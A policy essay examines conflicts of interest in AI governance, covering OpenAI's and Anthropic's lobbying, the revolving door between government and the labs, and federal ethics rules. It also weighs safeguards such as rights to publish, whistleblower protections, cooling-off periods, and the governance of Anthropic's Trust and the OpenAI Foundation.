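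Brennan questioned OpenAI's support for safety standards because of this history. She also objected that Lehane wants AI to spread widely but does little to stop technology companies from keeping most of the gains. Lehane proposes tax incentives for workers who learn to use AI, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new forms of profit-sharing. According to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*, Brennan pointed out that these measures don't oblige a company to share its wealth with workers or pay for the jobs it eliminates. She suggested reforming corporate taxes, rewarding employers who keep human workers, and limiting market power. Her economic criticism is stronger because it concerns what the plan contains. OpenAI's record is a reason to doubt that it will fight for strict standards, but it doesn't suggest that the standards are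 bad.

OpenAI may have changed its mind because the evidence changed or because its interests did. Models were much more dangerous in 2026 than in 2024, and a company that had opposed strict rules for weaker models could reasonably support them for more dangerous ones. The attack on Hugging Face can't explain the first change, because OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before the attack, but Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April could have contributed to it.

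The company's interests had also changed. California and New York already had frontier AI laws, so a similar one in Illinois would burden it less, and a national standard based on the three state laws might prevent something stricter. Public opinion had changed too. Lehane cites his own polling, in which 53% of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards and 24% wanted a pause. Someone who wanted to prevent a pause would have reason to offer safeguards.

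The details suggest that both explanations are partly right. SB 315 went further than existing state laws by requiring audits, so OpenAI's endorsement was more than a gesture. But the company has moved much less on liability. SB 1047 would have made developers pay for harm, while SB 315 relies on capped fines, and OpenAI had backed a shield against lawsuits just months before endorsing it. The evidence of a real change would be stronger if OpenAI supported a federal bill in 2027 that included the parts of SB 1047 that most threatened the company.

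### Anthropic by the same standard

In July 2024 Anthropic asked for major amendments to SB 1047, including an end to penalties before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Dario Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Anthropic endorsed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. In 2026 it funded Public First Action, which opposes federal laws that would override state laws. Amodei has called such federal laws "too blunt".

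Anthropic's political spending therefore matches its public statements more closely than Brockman's matches OpenAI's. But Anthropic would spend its money the same way if it expected strict rules to help it. A company with a reputation for safety could gain from rules that its competitors find harder to follow. Limits on chip exports, which Amodei supports, also hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper models.

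In February, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The same year, it spent $40 million on candidates who might impose limits by law. These actions are consistent if the company objects only to pausing alone, but a company that wanted credit for supporting limits that were unlikely to pass would also act this way.

The strongest evidence that Anthropic's positions are sincere is that it lost Pentagon business after refusing to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. A company that only wanted to please the people in power would have chosen other policies.

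### Moving between government and companies

Someone who moves from a lab to a government knows how engineers train models, which tests are easy to pass and what a company is likely to leave out of a report. CAISI and UK AISI need such people. A government official who joins a lab knows how officials make decisions and has contacts in government. Both kinds of move can improve policy, but the second mainly benefits the lab.

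Wei and colleagues give two early examples of moves from government to industry. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticized technology companies, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act that would have covered it. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, was once chief of staff to Gavin Newsom, the California governor who vetoed SB 1047. She had left his office years before the veto, so her career shows at most that OpenAI hired someone who knew the governor well.

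People also move from the industry into government. Scott Kupor of the Super Intelligence Force came from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI and is a main funder of Leading the Future. Sriram Krishnan, another former partner there, advised the Trump White House on AI.

The hope of a company job can affect an official's decisions before anyone offers her one. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules, because those people would have the best networks. An official who hopes for such an offer might avoid annoying the labs, or might write complicated rules so that companies would pay more for someone who understood them. Neither leaves any trace, so this is the hardest part of the revolving door to study.

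Dean Ball worked at the White House from April to August 2025. The Revolving Door Project credits him with the AI Action Plan and two executive orders, one to speed up permits for data centres and one to promote exports of American AI. Both orders helped companies like OpenAI, which hired him the following year. There is no public sign that he wrote them with OpenAI in mind, and he had argued for similar policies before he joined the government. He had also opposed SB 1047 while working at a think tank.

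The posts Ball kept are more unusual. He remains a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, whose former board members include the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The former director of the foundation's AI policy team is a senior adviser at CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. A think-tank title also lets an author publish under a neutral-sounding affiliation, although Ball discloses his employer. The watchdog's profile also lists him as an adviser to METR, which investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. If he still holds that role, a senior OpenAI employee advises one of the company's main outside examiners. The profile comes from a hostile source, and it doesn't suggest that he took part in the investigation.

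### The federal ethics rules

Three sets of federal rules cover most of these moves:

- While in office, an official may not work on a particular matter that affects her own finances, or those of a company with which she is negotiating for a job.
- For a year after joining the government, an official should normally stay out of matters that involve her former employer, unless her agency allows it.
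- After leaving, a former official may never represent someone else before the government on a specific case, such as a contract, that she worked on personally. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year.

These rules are better suited to contracts than to AI policy. An AI action plan or a general executive order doesn't involve named parties, so the permanent ban doesn't stop its author from lobbying about it later. If Ball's White House post counted as senior, the one-year ban would have lasted until August 2026, about a month into his new job, but it would only have stopped him from trying to influence his former office. He could still have advised OpenAI privately on how to approach that office, or published his views.

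President Biden ordered his appointees to sign a stricter ethics pledge, but Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term. An academic also told Wei and colleagues that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields, because their staff don't know the industry or its jobs.

### When the government has a stake

Officials can have conflicts of interest without changing jobs. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner in his own venture capital firm. The White House gave him written waivers in 2025 because it judged his remaining interests too small to affect his judgement. That November, the New York Times reported that he still had investments in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account.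 A waiver makes such an arrangement legal but doesn't remove the interest, and the person who granted Sacks's waivers worked for the same president he did.

The criminal law on financial conflicts doesn't cover the president, the vice president or members of Congress. Members must report most share trades within 45 days, but they may own shares in an AI company while voting on how to regulate it.

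An agency can also have a conflict of interest without owning shares in a company, if it relies on the company's model and lacks a good substitute. The NSA decides which models count as "covered" under the June order, and it has reportedly kept its own contract with Anthropic. If its analysts relied on Claude every day, a finding that Claude was dangerous would disrupt their work. The agency might delay the finding, or insist on keeping the model while others lost access.

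Owning part of an AI company would give the government a direct financial interest in it. In July, Kommersant's *FT* (2026) mentioned media reports that the administration was discussing government stakes in leading AI companies. It gave no names, percentages or terms, and no purchase of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic seems to have become public by early December. The idea is plausible, because the same administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

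If the government owned 10% of a lab worth $1 trillion, and the lab lost 5% of its value because regulators delayed a dangerous model, the Treasury would be $5 billion poorer on paper. The government would also have a reason to favour its own lab over others, for example when choosing suppliers or deciding whose model to restrict. In return, taxpayers would get a share of the profits. Brennan found no guarantee of this in Lehane's plan. The government might also get a seat on the board and learn about new models sooner. But if it only wanted information, it could require labs by law to provide it, without gaining a financial interest in the sale of their models.

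## Rules that protect independence and accountability

Most safeguards limit how much a conflict of interest can affect the work but don't remove the conflict, because some conflicts are unavoidable. A government can avoid a financial interest in a lab by not buying its shares, but an economist who studies the lab's private data has to depend on the lab, and so does an official who needs its engineers to explain a model.

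### A right to publish

In 1987 the drug company Boots paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its thyroid drug with cheaper versions. Her contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She found that the drugs were equivalent, and a leading medical journal accepted her paper. The company objected, and she withdrew the paper shortly before it was due to appear in January 1995. The journal published it in 1997.

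A written right to publish lets the researcher, rather than the company, decide whether her work comes out, though the company may comment on a draft. If the right is in her contract, she can go to court to enforce it. A company policy protects her less because managers can rewrite it, as OpenAI did several times while Brundage worked there. Even with a contract, the company can call her finding a trade secret, so the contract should name an outsider to settle such disputes.

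Reviewers can also stop a paper by never finishing their review. A time limit prevents this if silence past the deadline counts as approval. The US National Institutes of Health has described 30 to 60 days as a generally reasonable delay when a company needs to file a patent or remove confidential information. The limit should run from the first submission, because otherwise a reviewer could restart it by returning the draft with questions. A paper that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards may need more time, but the communications department shouldn't decide that.

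### Disclosure and "views are my own"

When authors disclose their pay and shares, readers can see how much they stand to gain. The American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to name any interested party that has paid them $10,000 or more over three years. A journal can reject a paper that breaks this rule, but nobody has that power over a company blog. An author can also obey the rule by writing that she owns shares, without saying whether they are worth $20,000 or $20 million.

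Disclosure can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was too high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they knew the guesser would learn how they were paid. The guessers allowed for the bias, but not enough. Policy research is very different from guessing the value of coins, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

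The notice "views are my own" means that an author's employer hasn't adopted her views, so nobody can hold OpenAI to a proposal in one of Dean Ball's essays. Readers still don't know who edited the essay, whether the author left anything out, or whether she could safely have written the opposite. Ball told readers more when he promised that nobody at OpenAI would approve his newsletter. A complete notice would also state what the author owns and who read the draft. A colleague could expose a lie about these facts, but nobody can disprove an author's claim that a view is her own.

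### Study plans, data and funding

Researchers can register a study by giving an outside registry their question, data and method before they see the results. If no paper follows, readers know a result is missing, and if the method changes, they can ask why. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may explain part of that drop.

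Journals can require researchers to register their studies, but no one can require this of a company that publishes its own reports. A lab could also look at its data first and register only the studies that seemed likely to give the results it wanted.

Access to a company's data lets outsiders study questions the company would rather avoid. Before the 2020 US election, Meta let academics study how Facebook and Instagram affected politics. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans and had the final say over their papers. However, Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms, and the Commission can fine a platform that refuses. A company can still weaken this right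 by supplying data too coarse to show a problem, and protecting users' privacy is a legitimate reason to remove some detail.

Funding is at arm's length when the company that pays can't choose the researchers or cut them off for an unwelcome result. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants alongside its own policy ideas. Applicants to a company-run programme have an obvious reason not to annoy the company. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is a better model. Since 1980 it has taken its core funding from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers, while independent scientists choose and review the studies. An AI version would need money committed for several years, because a lab that could stop paying each year would still have influence.

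### Protection for employees who speak out

Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested shares at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law gave him little protection. A legal limit on non-disparagement terms would stop a company from making people choose between pay they have earned and their right to criticise it. Former employees could ask a court to strike out the clause. But the company could still offer new money for a signature, or rely on a confidentiality agreement broad enough to have the same effect.

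In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
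- let staff raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets;
- not punish people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The following year, California's SB 53 turned part of this into law. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague who can investigate, and may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if that work is legal. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal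 reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

However, the protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors and probably most economists, and it doesn't cover talking to a journalist.

The act's definition of risk also leaves some employees unprotected. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Her concerns probably did not involve a catastrophic risk as the act defines it, so she could not have used the act to make OpenAI prove its explanation.

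The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. People can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities fail to act by the deadline, normally three months, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. National courts enforce these rules, so an engineer in San Francisco would have trouble using them.

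The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill gaps in who is protected under SB 53 and which dangers are covered under EU law. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the act would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to the public.

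Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* announced that 22 groups backed it, but the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee has jurisdiction. Only one of that committee's 23 members had co-sponsored the bill by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. In late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

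Congress could also weaken existing protection. A House package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the package replaced all of California's SB 53 without a substitute for its chapter on employees, safety staff there would lose their best legal protection.

### Rules for officials

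A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving between government and industry. The one-year federal ban on lobbying a former agency still lets a senior official start work at a lab the day after leaving government. Under a stricter rule in bank supervision, a senior examiner may not work for a bank she oversaw until a year after she leaves, and regulators can fine her or bar her from the industry for breaking the rule. A similar rule would make CAISI's lead testers less tempted to please a future employer. If the rule were badly written, a lab could get around it by paying a former tester through a law firm or think tank.

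Recusal requires people to stay out of decisions that affect their own interests. In government, agency ethics offices supervise it and prosecutors can enforce the criminal rules, but an official can evade it by informally advising a colleague. It also works poorly for someone whose whole job is AI policy, since almost every decision affects the big labs. Companies could also use recusal, for example by keeping a lab's chief lobbyist out of approving economic research, so that the economists have less reason to worry about the political effect of their results. The company's board would have to enforce this rule.

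Public logs of meetings show who has had access to officials. The European Commission requires its managers to publish their meetings with lobbyists, but an entry such as "AI policy" reveals little, and a phone call may not appear at all. In many of its proceedings, the US Federal Communications Commission also requires lobbyists to file a summary of their arguments within two business days. Opponents can then answer those arguments, which is hard to do when a log gives only names and dates.

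### The Trust and the Foundation

Shareholders normally elect directors and can remove or sue them, so directors have good reason to put profit first. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, says Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer for the company whatever they thought of him. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public. But this legal form doesn't let the public remove directors who ignore the public interest, so each company has also given another body power over its board.

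Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he asked whether the Trust really elected a majority.

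Anthropic's October filing for its stock market flotation supports his caution. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-compiled summary, reports that the Trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but a committee that the founders are likely to control has to agree, so the Trust has full control of three seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

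The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. Its powers date from a reorganisation in October 2025, which the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed on conditions.

| | Anthropic's Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Five trustees with no stake in the company | A board that shared nearly all its members with the company's board in 2025 |
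| Financial interest | None | About 26% of the company at the reorganisation |
| Power over directors | Elects three and nominates a fourth | Appoints and can remove all of them |
| Power over a release | Only through directors | Its safety committee can halt one |
| Outside enforcement | Very limited | The two attorneys general |

The Foundation has more formal power than the Trust, but the Trust is more independent. A Foundation director who wants to stop a launch may have to overrule a decision that she helped make as a director of the company, and the delay could reduce the value of the Foundation's shares. The trustees don't have these conflicts, but they can't order a halt. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that they can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly either. They would have to persuade or replace directors, and a model could be in use before they finished.

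Both arrangements could also change. The 2023 design let large supermajorities of stockholders alter the Trust without the trustees' consent. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can now overrule it. A paper described by Fortune (2026) preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's and identified investors' power to end the Trust as the key difference. That power protects investors from bad trustees, but they could also use it to remove good trustees whose decisions cost them money. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure hurt its IPO, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

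The only clear case of either body overruling management came in 2023, when the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman. The board had the legal power to do so, but he returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft and other investors joined the staff in pressing for his return, and that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. There is no public case of the Trust overruling Anthropic's managers, or of the Foundation overruling OpenAI's since 2025, although either may have influenced decisions privately.

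Recursive self-improvement could be a much harder test for the trustees. In Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic makes it the core business plan and claims that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Trustees who thought it too dangerous would have to oppose the plan that investors had relied on when they bought their shares.

### Safeguards against each path of influence

| Path of influence | Safeguards that help most | What can still get through |
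|---|---|---|
| Hiring people who already agree | Arm's-length funding for people outside | The company's own staff remain a biased sample |
| Steering analysts towards safe subjects | Outside data access; arm's-length funding | Subjects outsiders don't know about |
| Blocking or delaying a paper | Right to publish; time limit; registered plan | Claims that a finding is a trade secret |
| Softening a result | Registered plan; outside data access | A cheerful title or summary |
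| Punishing or silencing critics | Whistleblower law; limits on non-disparagement | Dull assignments and missed promotions |
| Lobbying in private | Meeting logs; disclosure of interests | Phone calls and vague entries |
| Officials' hopes of a company job | Cooling-off period; recusal | An offer that comes after the ban ends |
| Executives putting profit first | A body like the Trust or the Foundation | Pressure from staff and investors |

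### A finding that managers hold back

Suppose an economist at a lab finds that businesses using its model hire 15% fewer junior staff. Her manager accepts the result but wants to delay publishing it until the company can announce a retraining scheme. OpenAI's economists reportedly complained of something similar.

Whistleblower law would not help her. Nobody has broken a law, SB 53 probably doesn't cover her job, and the federal bill concerns dangers to public safety, health and national security. A limit on non-disparagement agreements would let her resign and say that the company was withholding research, but her confidentiality obligations would still stop her from giving the figure. Requiring her to disclose her shares would achieve nothing, because there is no paper in which to disclose them.

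A right to publish with a 60-day limit would let her release the paper on day 61. If her manager thought the method was flawed, he could publish a reply. But she would need the courage to defy him. If she had registered the study, an economist elsewhere could ask what had happened to it, even if she kept quiet. Outside access to the data might let that economist find the 15% independently. The right to publish works fastest, but registration and outside access matter more if most employees would rather not fight their employer.

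### A bill that burdens a competitor

Suppose a policy analyst drafts a bill that requires developers to monitor every use of their most capable models. Her employer runs its models on its own computers and can comply easily. A competitor that publishes its model weights can't, because it never sees what most users do. The analyst may sincerely believe the rule is necessary, and her employer has every right to propose it. Lehane (2026) explains in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI, for example, openly campaigns for mandatory national rules and supports state bills.

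A right to publish would not help here, because the analyst's employer likes her draft. Whistleblower protection is also irrelevant, and a cooling-off period matters only if she has recently left government. The useful safeguards show who wrote the text. The European Parliament requires the lead member on a bill to list the organisations that gave input on it. If a congressional committee published the analyst's draft with her employer's name on it, the competitor could explain the problem before the vote. The committee might then replace monitoring with stricter tests before release. Recusal would help if the staff member handling the bill was also negotiating for a job at the lab.

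The committee might still keep the clause, and it could be right to. A model that nobody can monitor may be too dangerous to publish, even if a competitor's employee first proposed the clause.

### What the safeguards cost

Strict cooling-off rules can keep experts out of government. Suppose a tester earns $180,000 at an agency and could earn $600,000 at a lab. A one-year ban on joining a lab would cost her $420,000 if she spent that year in a job at her old salary, and she may decide never to join the agency. The government could pay her during the ban, or apply it only to labs whose models she had judged. A short ban makes more sense in AI than in most fields, because what she knows about unreleased models goes out of date within months.

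Safeguards can make people inside companies less candid. If staff expect outsiders to read every draft, they may raise doubts only in conversation, leaving investigators without a record after an accident. Registered study plans mostly avoid this problem because they reveal a study's question and method but not the staff's internal arguments. Meeting logs should likewise cover lobbying but not an engineer's call to warn an agency about a weakness in its website.

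Leaks are the most dangerous side effect of protecting whistleblowers. An employee who warns that a model can help design a pathogen may have to describe what it produced. SB 53 reduces this risk by protecting only reports made to officials or to people in the company who can act on them, but if they ignore her, she has no other protected way to report. The "Right to Warn" signatories and the EU would both allow public disclosure in some circumstances. American law could also let an employee say publicly that her warning was ignored, while still forbidding her to release the technical details. She could then tell a newspaper that her company had released a model that failed a biological weapons test, without revealing what the model had written.
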